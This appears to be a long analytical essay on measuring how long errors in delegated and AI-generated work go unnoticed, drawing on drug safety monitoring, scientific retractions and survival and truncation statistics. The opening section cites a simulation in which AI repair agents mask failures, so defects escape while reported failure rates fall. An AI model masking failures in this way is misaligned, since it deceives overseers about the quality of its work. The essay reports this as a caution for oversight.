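In open-source projects, *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no robust increase in defect-related activity after developers adopted AI tools. The share of code changes that fixed bugs rose by a statistically insignificant 3.63 percent, and testing did not change much. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only errors that people found and fixed, so the result would look the same if AI tools had introduced more errors and developers had become less likely to notice them.

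Companies that sell tools for monitoring software teams report larger effects. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of data from 22,000 developers and finds that bugs, incidents and rework are rising faster than output. FeatBit's *AI-assisted coding bug risk and safe efficiency gains* (2026), a compilation by another vendor, gives the Faros figures as 28 percent more bugs and three times as many incidents per pull request (a proposed code change). If those figures are right, incidents grew much faster than recorded bugs, which could mean that more errors are escaping. But one error can cause several incidents, and a company may start logging incidents more carefully, so the figures are not an escape rate. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* (2026), based on more than 400 companies, finds no typical result. Some teams had 50 percent more defects, while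 others improved. Both Faros and DX have a commercial interest in persuading companies to measure this.

AI repair tools could also reduce reported failures while letting more defects escape. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates AI agents that both write code and respond to failures. In the simulation, more defects can escape when the agents' repairs mask failures, even in highly capable teams. The paper therefore warns managers not to treat a falling change failure rate (the share of releases that cause a failure) as evidence that AI is helping, unless separate figures for planned releases and for the intensity of failures support the same conclusion. A simulation cannot show how often masking happens in practice.

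A company that wants to compare its removal efficiency before and after adopting an AI tool should group errors by when they entered the code, because many of the bugs reported in the first months with the tool will come from older code. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial study of feedback to developers, assigns each defect to the date the faulty code was committed. It then divides the number of defects by tasks completed and, separately, by hours worked, so that a period does not look worse merely because people produced more. The company also has to track code written before and after adoption for the same length of time after release.

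## Following approved drugs until a harm is found

Drug regulators have decades of experience in following products after release. The clinical trials that manufacturers run before approval can show whether a drug works, but they easily miss rare or slow harms. Researchers at Yale found that most of the main trials behind US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has less than a one in ten chance of producing a single case.

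Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval, which they call pharmacovigilance. Approval is the handover point, so a harm that nobody has recognised by then is an escape. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the safety plans for a group of Japanese drugs listed 155 important identified risks at approval and 198 eight years later. Of the 43 additions, 14 had already been listed as potential risks and 29 were new. Not all of these were failures of the original testing, because drugs approved for further uses in those years gained far more new safety concerns than the rest.

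### From a suspicion to a warning

Before a reaction is reported, somebody has to suspect that the drug caused it, rather than the illness or something else. This is easier when the label already mentions the reaction. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) compared three reactions listed on the drug's label from the start with three that were not. The median time from the start of the reaction to the FDA receiving a report was between 99 and 126 days for the labelled reactions, depending on the drug, and between 173 and 328 days for the unlabelled ones. After the FDA published advice about the unlabelled reactions, their median fell to between 16 and 87 days. Part of that drop may be artificial, because the counts end little more than a year after the first advice on each drug, perhaps too soon for the slowest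 reports to arrive. All six reactions also received heavy media coverage, so they are not a typical sample.

Paperwork adds little delay. In Italy, a local official has seven days to enter a report in the national database, according to *Pharmacovigilance workflow in Europe and Italy and pharmacovigilance terminology*.

Regulators then search the reports for statistical signals, where a drug and a reaction appear together unusually often. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of a drug's reports that mention the reaction by the same share for other drugs. If 5 percent of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1 percent for other drugs, the ratio is 5. Hashiguchi and colleagues counted a signal when the ratio was above 2, there were at least three reports, and a statistical test indicated that the result was unlikely to be due to chance.

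On this and two similar measures, signals appeared 2 to 10 months after a drug's release for the labelled reactions and 18 to 44 months after release for the others. If every report had arrived within 15 days, the signal for pancreatitis with the diabetes drug exenatide would have appeared about three years earlier. But the FDA published its first advice on exenatide in October 2007, before any of the three measures reached its threshold, and the publicity may have prompted some of the reports that later produced the signal.

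A signal can be a false alarm, so the regulator has to assess it. In the European Union, officials first confirm the signal, and a safety committee then decides how urgent it is and examines the evidence, according to *Signal management and risk minimization strategy*. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) analysed 172 signals that the committee assessed between 2012 and 2016. Of these, 101 led to a change in the product information and 71 led to no action beyond routine monitoring. Some delay at this step is therefore needed to avoid frightening patients away from useful drugs. More than half of the signals, 92, concerned drugs that had been on the market for over 15 years.

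The last step is a warning or a withdrawal. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified*, a study of cases from 1997 to 2019, found that the first published description of a reaction came a median of 7.5 years after approval. Ten of the 13 post-approval warnings came in the same year as that description or the year after. Most of the delay for these reactions came before anyone had published a description.

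### How missing reports lengthen the delay

Much of this system depends on case reports that people send in unprompted. About two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on such reports, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. Most reactions are never reported, with the share as high as 94 percent in a review cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4 percent of 674 Canadian cases reached the national monitoring programme. Such estimates come from comparisons with closer monitoring of particular groups. The extent of under-reporting across whole reporting databases remains unknown, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026).

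A simple example shows the effect on the delay. Suppose that 50,000 people start taking a drug every month and one in 10,000 has a severe reaction soon afterwards, or five cases a month. If doctors reported every case at once, the third report would arrive after about 18 days on average. If they report one case in ten, it takes six months, and by then about 30 people have had the reaction. If they report one in twenty, it takes a year. For a drug with only 500 new patients a month, the third report would take about 50 years at the one-in-ten rate.

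Reporting also changes over time. According to *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, it can depend on how severe and well known the reaction is, how new the drug is, and how much media attention it gets. More reports do not necessarily mean faster discovery of serious harms. The German study notes that growth in the European database seems to come mainly from non-serious reactions reported by patients and other people outside the health professions.

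### Why drugs without a finding still count

Unlike most records of errors, drug data include a complete list of what was approved and when, so researchers can follow every drug forward from its approval date. Most drugs have no serious finding yet. A drug approved six years ago with no finding still provides information, because if it has a harm to find, the delay in finding it must be longer than six years. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored.

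The Kaplan-Meier method combines these incomplete observations with the complete ones. Each time a finding occurs, it calculates the share of drugs still under observation that got past that age without one, and it multiplies these shares together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

S(t) is the estimated share of drugs with no finding by age t. For each age up to t when a finding occurred, d is the number of drugs with a finding at that age, and n is the number under observation just before it.

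In an invented example of ten drugs, three receive a serious warning, after two, five and eight years on the market. The other seven have had none so far, but two of them have been on the market for only three years, two for six and three for ten.

| Years since approval | Drugs still under observation | New warnings | Share that got past this point | Estimated share with no warning so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
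| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 77% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 58% |

The method estimates that 42 percent of drugs receive a warning within eight years. Dividing three warnings by ten drugs gives 30 percent, which is too low because four of the drugs have not yet had eight years to receive one. Leaving those four out gives three in six, or 50 percent, which is too high because it ignores the years those drugs went without a warning. The last column plotted against time is a Kaplan-Meier curve, which starts at 100 percent and drops at each warning.

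The estimate assumes that recently approved drugs will fare as older ones did at the same age. If drugs or monitoring have changed, researchers need separate curves for each approval period. A curve also cannot distinguish a safe drug from one with an undiscovered harm, since neither has a recorded harm.

### What happened to the approved drugs

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, applied this method to all 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 annual volumes of a standard reference book for new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and added the drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. By 2000, 56 drugs, or 10.2 percent, had received a new boxed warning or been withdrawn. The Kaplan-Meier estimate for a full 25 years was higher, at 20 percent, because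 many of the drugs were still new. Half of these warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of approval, and half of the withdrawals came within two.

The FDA thought this analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). The delays do include more than detection time, because Lasser and colleagues measured them up to when a warning appeared in the reference book, which came out once a year. Some harms were also known before approval. For example, the FDA approved alosetron even though reports had already linked it to ischaemic colitis, a bowel disease, and the manufacturer later withdrew it for that reason. This harm would not count as an escape, because the FDA had decided to accept a known risk.

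Findings also spread slowly between similar drugs. Timolol, a heart drug, received a boxed warning about stopping treatment suddenly in 1983. Metoprolol and atenolol, from the same class, received the same warning in 1985 and 1987, and three others in the class still had none when Lasser and colleagues checked.

In 2014, Lasser and colleagues extended the work to 748 drugs approved up to 2009 in *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*. The Hospitalist reports that half of the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. This is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of seven years, which included withdrawals, and a longer study also has more time to pick up late warnings. The 2014 study found 26.7 boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law sped up approval, compared with 21.2 per 100 approved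 before it. Faster approval may have let more harms through, or monitoring may have improved.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They also counted the FDA's public safety communications, which can concern milder problems. After a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 drugs (32 percent) had at least one finding, and an estimated 30.8 percent had one within the first ten years. Among those 71 drugs, the median time to the first finding was 4.2 years. There is no median yet for all 222, because more than half have had no finding.

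### Did findings come sooner after 2007?

A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require safety studies and label changes. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) used the same three kinds of finding to compare 164 drugs approved before the law took effect with 396 approved afterwards. Every drug had at least five years of follow-up. Among drugs with a finding in those five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

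The share of drugs with a finding also fell, from 20.7 to 14.4 percent, so the shorter median time may not be an improvement. Judging from the published quartiles, about 11 percent of the newer drugs had a finding within two and a half years, a level that the older drugs took about three years to reach. After that, only about another 4 percent of the newer drugs had a first finding before year five, compared with 10 percent of the older ones. The median therefore fell partly because there were fewer late findings. The newer drugs may have had fewer harms that take years to appear, but the median would also fall if people had become worse at finding such harms, as it did in the example of the consultancy whose customers stopped checking.

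Neither change is conclusive. The difference in shares could be due to chance, and after adjusting for drug type, Doernberg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the time to a first finding. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* quotes them as suggesting that the law's deadlines for negotiating label changes could explain the earlier actions. If so, the FDA would have acted faster on harms it already knew about.

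How soon a harm is found seems to depend heavily on how many people use the drug and whether anyone is looking for harms. Among newer drugs in the study, those for rare diseases took about eight times as long to reach a first finding, though the margin of error was wide. Drugs for which the FDA had required further studies reached it in about a third of the time. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on early evidence. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The extra analyses may have revealed harms, but the FDA may also have asked for them where it already had doubts.

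### A list that holds only withdrawn drugs

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that companies or regulators withdrew somewhere in the world, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The first report of a harmful reaction came a median of 8 years after launch, and the first withdrawal came a median of 6 years after that report. For drugs launched after 1960, these medians were 4 and 3 years.

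First reports came sooner for drugs launched more recently, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring and reporting. But the delays in their list would get somewhat shorter even if nothing had improved, for the same reason that recent errors always seem to have short latencies. A drug launched in 2005 could be on the list only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, while one launched in 1965 could have a delay of more than 40. Statisticians call this right truncation, and correcting for it takes different methods and stronger assumptions than correcting for censoring.

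The time from first report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently for drugs launched after 1960. This is fairly discouraging, because truncation should have made this delay appear to shrink too. But the result mostly concerns regulators' decisions. Of the 462 drugs, 179 were withdrawn in only one country, so regulators elsewhere either judged the same evidence differently or had never approved the drug. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* makes the related argument that withdrawals are a poor measure of drug safety because they are rare and factors other than a drug's safety can influence them.

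### A register of all delegated work

An organisation can follow its own delegated work in the same way if it keeps a register of every output that passes the handover point, including those with no known error, which an error log would leave out. Each row should give the type of work, the AI system and version that produced it, the handover date, and the date an error was first found, if any. Software can fill in most of this automatically.

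Suppose the consultancy hands over 400 reports in the first half of one year, and people find errors in 40 of them within six months. A year later it hands over 1,200, and people find errors in 60 within six months. The log now contains 50 percent more faulty reports, but their share of the reports in the register has fallen from 10 to 5 percent. Either the reports have improved or people are finding a smaller share of the errors. The firm can investigate by rechecking a random sample of reports from the register.

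The register should also record when people last used each output. If nobody has opened a report since March, its errors have had little chance of being found since then, much as a drug's harms are hard to detect when few patients take it. The firm can count follow-up time up to the last use and treat the report as censored from then on. This is valid only if people stopped using the report for reasons unrelated to errors. If a team quietly replaces the AI-written code it trusts least, the worst outputs leave the register before anyone records an error in them, and the estimate for the rest will be too favourable. The register should therefore also record why each output was retired.

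When someone finds an error, the firm can use the register to find other outputs from the same system and version and check them immediately. For the heart drugs, the same warning took four years to pass from the first label to the third.

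## Delays in correcting published science

When a scientific paper turns out to be seriously wrong or dishonest, its journal can retract it to warn readers not to rely on it. The paper usually stays online with a notice attached. Publication is the handover point, so the faults behind a retraction are escapes. Some are honest mistakes and others are fabrications. An author knows about a fabrication from the start, so its discovery has to mean the moment when somebody else recognises it.

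After a flawed paper is published, someone has to notice the problem, the journal has to investigate and retract the paper, and everyone who relied on it has to find out and correct their own work. Each step adds a delay. Most published figures measure the time from publication to retraction, so they combine the first two delays and leave out the third.

### From publication to retraction

In *Slaying the Undead*, Joëts and Mignon (2025) analysed 25,480 retracted research articles from the Retraction Watch database. The average time from publication to retraction was 1,045 days, or nearly three years, but the median was 640 days. Journals retracted a quarter of the articles within 285 days and three quarters within 1,387 days, and the slowest retraction took 81 years.

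The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of very slow retractions raises it. Five papers retracted after 200, 400, 640, 1,000 and 3,000 days have a median of 640 days and a mean of 1,048. If the last one had taken 6,000 days, the mean would be 1,648 and the median would not change. The standard deviation in the real data, 1,225 days, is larger than the mean, which also indicates a long tail, since no delay can be shorter than zero. The median describes a typical retracted paper, but the mean is more useful for estimating harm because multiplying it by the number of papers gives the total time they stood uncorrected.

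Misconduct accounts for many of the longest delays. In *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine*, the median delay was 273 days for errors, 927 days for research misconduct, and 1,614 days for cases involving both research and publication misconduct. Earlier studies cited in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found a smaller gap, with 28 to 40 months for misconduct and 23 to 24 for honest mistakes. Joëts and Mignon found that papers with data problems took about 51 percent longer to retract than papers withdrawn for unspecified reasons, which they attribute to the difficulty of investigating such cases. Fabricated data may also be harder to notice, and a single figure for the whole delay does not distinguish slow detection from slow investigation.

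Differences between fields are less certain. In Joëts and Mignon's main model, no field differed significantly from the reference field, geography. But geography made up only 0.02 percent of the sample, or about five articles, so the model had little chance of detecting a difference. Among papers retracted after two to five years, computer science papers took 64 percent longer than geography papers. Among those retracted after more than five years, dentistry papers took 20 percent longer. These results rest on even fewer geography papers, and grouping papers by how long they took to retract can distort the comparison.

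### How mass retractions shift the averages

Paper mills are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell authorship on them. Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates* attributes about a fifth of the health and life science papers retracted between 2016 and 2025 to paper mills. Publishers often find these papers in bulk, so a single investigation can lead to thousands of retractions.

Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions and found large differences in timing.

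| Publisher | Retractions | Median days from publication to retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 480 |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 940 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 758 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 651 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 818 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 1,568 |
| ACM | 354 | 189 |

Hindawi and IEEE account for 47 percent of these retractions, so any overall average depends heavily on two publishers. Hindawi's retractions rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, when its new owner, Wiley, was removing paper-mill articles. ACM, a society for computer scientists, issued 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, for papers in two sets of conference proceedings. IEEE, an engineering society, has by far the shortest median delay. Oppenlaender takes this as evidence that retracting papers on a large scale need not be slow, but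 most of IEEE's notices give little or no explanation, so it is hard to tell what kind of fault IEEE found so quickly.

Suppose a group of journals normally retracts 1,000 papers a year, on average 1,200 days after publication. One year, a publisher uncovers a paper mill and retracts another 4,000 papers, which had been out for 480 days on average. The overall average falls to 624 days, although people took as long as ever to find the other errors. If the mill's papers had been ten years old, the average would have risen to 3,160 days. As with the SPAC warrants, it helps to publish the figures with and without the batch.

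*Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* (2026), a non-peer-reviewed preprint, reports a similar effect for computer-generated papers. Their median delay before retraction was about 600 days, compared with more than 1,300 for retractions in the United States and Japan, where image and data problems are more common. The preprint attributes the difference to publishers finding computer-generated papers in batches when they audit a special issue. This is weak evidence. For example, the text puts Sichuan Normal University in a cluster with medians of 570 to 640 days, but the preprint's table gives the university a median of 1,238 days.

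### Shorter delays and more retractions

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) groups 107 million works published from 1992 to 2021 by publication year, which avoids mixing old and new papers in one average. Journals had retracted about 31,000 of these works. The median delay before retraction fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about 2 years for those from the last decade.

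Venturini and colleagues conclude that detection has become faster, but part of the fall in delays is due to right truncation, as in the list of withdrawn drugs. Truncation affects older results too. In *Retractions Occurring More Quickly*, Palmer reported that the average delay had dropped from 50 months before 2002 to 24 months afterwards, but the researchers warned that some recent papers might not yet have been recognised as faulty. Truncation also affects the average of eight months for COVID-19 papers in *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024), since the oldest of those papers were only about four years old. However, the pandemic papers received unusual scrutiny, so some of their speed may be real.

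Retractions have also become more common. Venturini and colleagues estimate that the share of papers retracted doubled every 5.6 years, reaching 0.12 percent for papers published in 2021. That share is the product of three others:

share of papers retracted = share with a serious fault × share of those faults found × share of those found that lead to a retraction

A rising share of retractions can mean more errors, better detection or stricter journals. If 1 percent of papers are seriously faulty, people find 24 percent of those and journals retract half of the ones found, 0.12 percent of all papers are retracted. The share is the same if 2 percent are seriously faulty, people find only 12 percent of those and journals still retract half.

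Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, thinks better detection is the main explanation for the rise in retractions. In Bradford's article he compares it to cancer screening, which makes a disease look more common because doctors find more cases. More papers are online now, and software can compare images and text. Venturini and colleagues note that the share of authors with a retraction has grown at almost the same rate as the share of papers retracted, which they think is hard to explain by editorial changes alone. But better detection would also raise both shares, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate it from a rise in misconduct.

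The retracted papers from 1992 had a median delay of 21 years, so about half of their retractions came after roughly 2013. The papers cannot have acquired new faults in the meantime, so people must have been searching old work more thoroughly, or journals must have become more willing to retract it. This does not rule out a rise in misconduct among newer papers, and Oransky expects generative AI to make the paper-mill problem worse.

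### Who finds the errors

Retraction notices are a poor record of who found an error, because an editor who acts on a reader's email may appear in the notice while the reader does not. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (Grieneisen and Zhang, 2012) covers 3,510 notices that named whoever had called for the retraction. About 56 percent named authors, and 60 percent named the journal, its editors or its publisher, with some naming both. Investigations by the authors' own institutions played a part in 10 percent of these retractions.

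Authors seem to find many of the honest mistakes. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* (Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues, 2024) covers 884 medical retractions over problems with data or analysis, excluding gross misconduct. Authors started the process in 40 percent of cases, more than any other group, but 31 percent of the notices did not identify who had started it. (The abstract's figure of 58 percent is the share of notices that listed authors as retracting the paper.) The median delay was one year. Typical mistakes included switching the experimental and control groups, which an author with the original data can spot more easily than a reader.

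Outsiders matter more for prominent papers. The blogger deevybee (2026) searched PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, for comments made before retraction. Deevybee expected to find them for 10 to 20 percent of retracted papers, but found them for 58 percent of the highly cited papers retracted between 2021 and 2025. This figure does not exactly measure the share of retractions that outsiders prompted, because somebody may have written privately to the journal before the first public comment, and the comment may have concerned a different problem. Less cited papers also have fewer readers to find their faults.

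### From a public concern to a retraction

Many papers draw criticism without being retracted. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) covers 153,943 papers. Its percentages imply that about 9,100 had drawn comments and that journals had retracted about 2,960. Some comments are about minor points and others only record a retraction, so the difference between the two numbers is not a count of ignored errors.

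When a journal publishes a correction or a formal expression of concern before retracting an article, the date of that notice shows that the journal knew of a problem by then. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found 40 articles that were retracted after such a notice. The median time from the first notice to retraction was 8.9 months, and the longest was more than six years. These figures exclude any time the journals spent considering the problem before publishing the first notice.

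Retraction Watch's *Anatomy of a retraction* (2025) describes a case that took six years. After comments on PubPeer, a first investigation found further problems. The UK's Medical Research Council then began a second, but appointing a panel took two years, partly during the pandemic. The panel worked from July 2021 to December 2022 and decided that the journals should retract two papers. The journals received the results six months later, and after four more months one of them replied that an author had appealed.

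Journals can act faster once an institution has reached a clear finding. After the University of Cologne found in 2016 that the biologist Tina Wenz had committed misconduct, journals retracted the remaining papers within three to nine months, according to Retraction Watch's *The retraction countdown* (2017). *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry* reports that critics raised concerns about the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii in 2000, but that public confirmation of his fraud came only in 2012, with a recommendation to retract 183 trials. The same article reports that investigations by the US Office of Research Integrity took 20 months on average between 2001 and 2010.

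These cases are atypical, since slow ones attract attention and the US office deals with alleged misconduct. But 20 months is almost as long as the median time from publication to retraction in Joëts and Mignon's data, about 21 months. Treating time to retraction as detection latency could therefore greatly overstate how long errors stay unnoticed.

### After the retraction

A quick retraction does not stop an error from spreading. Joëts and Mignon mention a May 2020 paper by Mehra and colleagues that its journal retracted the next month. By February 2025, other works had cited the paper 1,872 times, though some of those citations probably discuss the retraction itself.

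Wikipedia keeps every version of its articles, so researchers can date each correction. Shi, Yu and colleagues traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition for *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2026) and classed 845 as problematic. Editors had added 608 of these before the paper was retracted. They added the other 237 after the retraction without mentioning it. Shi and colleagues suggest that some editors were using old downloaded copies or had taken the reference from another work. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added a warning in the text for 103. The other 278, or 33 percent, were still uncorrected.

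The median time to correct a Wikipedia citation of a retracted paper was 3.68 years, a Kaplan-Meier estimate that includes citations not yet corrected. This delay is measured from the retraction or the citation's appearance on Wikipedia, whichever came later, so it is in addition to the time taken to retract the paper. The median was 228 days for the physical sciences, about 5 years for the health sciences and 7.4 years for the life sciences.

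Shi and colleagues then estimated how various factors were related to the rate of correction, which is a hazard, like the detection rate. A hazard ratio of 2 means that corrections happen at twice the rate.

| Factor | Ratio of correction rates |
|---|---|
| RetractionBot has flagged the citation | 2.34 |
| The cited paper is free to read | 1.68 |
| The article described the paper as disputed from the start | 1.63 |
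| More posts about the paper on Twitter | 1.62 |
| The Wikipedia article belongs to more categories | 1.27 |
| More academic citations of the paper | 0.85 |

(For the counts of posts, categories and academic citations, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.)

RetractionBot is a program that marks retracted papers in an article's reference list. Shi and colleagues did not count this mark as a correction, because many readers never look at the references. Human editors were more than twice as likely to act once the mark was there, but the number of people who had edited an article made no significant difference. Highly cited papers took longer to correct, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge an established source. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the bot caused the faster corrections, but its results suggest that telling editors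 exactly which citation is faulty works better than relying on many editors to notice.

An organisation that delegates work can apply this by recording who received each output and which later documents reuse it. When someone finds an error, the organisation can notify each recipient and log when each copy is corrected. The consultancy in the earlier example issued its corrected report on 14 August. If the customer's purchasing plan still assumes 14 percent growth in December, the error is still causing harm four months after the firm recorded it as corrected.

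## Estimating latency when many errors are still unfound

Drug withdrawals and retractions both seem to have become faster, partly because the slow cases from recent years are not yet in the data. This distortion, called right truncation, affects any log that contains only discovered errors. It can make checking appear to have improved or worsened when it has not changed, depending on how an analyst sorts the log.

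Suppose a firm starts delegating work in 2022. Every year 1,000 errors enter the work, all on 1 January to keep the sums simple, and during each year people find half of the remaining errors. The table shows the firm's log at the end of 2024. Each row is an *entry cohort*, meaning all the errors that entered in the same period.

| Year of entry | Found in 2022 | Found in 2023 | Found in 2024 | Total found | Average latency of those found |
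|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 875 | 13 months |
| 2023 | | 500 | 250 | 750 | 10 months |
| 2024 | | | 500 | 500 | 6 months |
| Average latency of that year's finds | 6 months | 10 months | 13 months | | |

The true average latency is 18 months if discoveries fall in the middle of the year on average, but every average in the table is lower. Latency seems to fall from 13 months to 6 when errors are grouped by year of entry, because the errors from 2024 that take longer to find have not been found yet. When errors are grouped by year of discovery, it seems to rise from 6 months to 13, because there were no old errors to find in 2022.

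Epidemiologists face the same choice when they measure the delay between two events, such as infection and illness. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) recommends grouping cases by the first event and correcting for truncation. Grouping by the second event avoids truncation, but the average delay then shifts as the epidemic grows or shrinks, and that shift is generally harder to correct.

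The simplest remedy is to compare cohorts at the same age. After one year, people had found 500 errors from each cohort, so nothing had changed. Another option is to leave out recent cohorts, as Venturini and colleagues did when they ended their retraction study with papers from 2021. But a firm that waited three years before judging a cohort would often be judging AI systems it no longer used.

The Kaplan-Meier method does not help here because it needs a list of the cases without a finding. A regulator can list the drugs it has approved and a firm can list its reports, but nobody can list unfound errors.

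### Projecting later discoveries

Insurers must estimate how many claims are still to come. An accident in December may not lead to a claim until March, but the insurer must set money aside for it at the end of the year. The standard tool, the chain-ladder method, uses older cohorts to project how newer ones will develop. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) extends the method to late reports of disease, and notes that it assumes no particular distribution of delays.

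For the firm's log, the calculation has three steps:

1. The 2022 and 2023 cohorts have both been open for two years. Their combined finds grew from 1,000 after one year to 1,500 after two, a factor of 1.5.
2. Only the 2022 cohort has been open for three years. Its finds grew from 750 to 875 in the third year, a factor of about 1.17.
3. The 2023 cohort should therefore reach 750 × 1.17, or 875, by the end of its third year. The 2024 cohort should reach 500 × 1.5 × 1.17, which is also 875.

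The projection removes the false trend but counts only 875 of the 1,000 errors that entered each year. The log contains no discoveries after the third year, so the method has no factor for them. *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) uses a related insurance model that requires the longest possible delay to be shorter than the period the data cover. This assumption is easier to accept for insurance claims, which often have a deadline set by the policy, than for errors, which can stay hidden indefinitely.

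A one-off review can also distort the projection. Suppose that one in 2024 had turned up 50 extra errors from 2022 and 100 from 2023. The factors would rise to 1.6 and 1.23, and the projection for the 2024 cohort would be 987 instead of 875, even though nobody planned to repeat the review. An analyst can exclude these errors from the projection if the log records how people found each error.

### Fewer errors or slower detection

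In 2025 the firm switches to a new AI system. At the end of the year, the log contains 250 errors from the 2025 cohort, half the usual number. The chain-ladder method projects 438 by the end of the third year instead of the usual 875, because it assumes that people find the new system's errors as quickly as the old system's. On that assumption, the new system makes half as many errors.

The new system could equally well make as many errors as before, but harder ones to spot, so that people find a quarter of the remaining errors each year instead of half. Or half of its errors could be ones that nobody at the firm or its customers can recognise, while the other half are as easy to find as before.

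| | Half as many errors | Slower detection | Half of the errors unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that entered in 2025 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Found in the first year | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Found in the second year | 125 | 188 | 125 |
| Found in the third year | 63 | 141 | 63 |
| Still unfound after three years | 63 | 422 | 563 |

At the end of 2025, the log fits all three explanations. If people had become slower at finding every kind of error, the firm could tell from its older cohorts, which would also show fewer finds than usual in 2025. But if only the new system's errors are harder to find, the older cohorts will look normal. Waiting another year would help the firm distinguish slower detection from fewer errors, if detection rates stay constant. Waiting would never reveal the unrecognisable errors, because the first and third columns have the same finds every year.

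To tell these cases apart, the firm needs information from outside the log. If it re-examined a random tenth of its 2025 work thoroughly enough to find every error, it would expect to find about 25 new errors in the first case and 75 in the other two. Planting known errors would show how often reviewers miss them, although the planted errors would have to resemble the ones the new system makes. The firm should also check how much work the system produced and how much of it people used.

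### How growth hides slow detection

Organisations that hand over more work each year face a further problem, even when the log covers a long period. Suppose the detection rate, h, is constant, so that an unfound error is equally likely to be found at any age, and the number of errors entering grows at a continuous rate r.

An error found today after s years entered when the inflow of errors was smaller than it is now, by a factor of e^(−rs). Of the errors that entered then, a share e^(−hs) was still unfound today. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(h+r)s), the same pattern that a detection rate of h + r would produce without growth. The average latency of the errors found today is therefore

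observed mean latency = 1 / (h + r)

while the true mean is 1/h. If growth has continued for long enough, the same formula gives the average for the whole log.

With h at 0.5 a year, people find about 39 percent of the remaining errors each year, and the true mean latency is 24 months. If entries double every year, r is ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Detection rate per year | True mean latency | Observed mean if entries double every year |
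|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 10 months |
| 0.25 | 48 months | 13 months |

When the detection rate halves, errors last two years longer on average, but the observed mean rises by less than three months, a change that a manager could easily dismiss as noise.

The formula comes from the study of epidemics. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, examine the biases that arise when health officials trace patients back to the people who infected them. During exponential growth, recently infected people greatly outnumber those infected longer ago, so short intervals are overrepresented. With figures based on the 2014–15 Ebola outbreak, this and other biases could make researchers underestimate the number of people each patient infects by as much as 20 percent. The bias is larger when growth is faster. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) assumes that early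 infections in Wuhan grew at a rate of 0.25 a day, doubling in less than three days. At that rate, a delay that ends at a constant rate and has a true mean of five days would appear to average 2.2 days.

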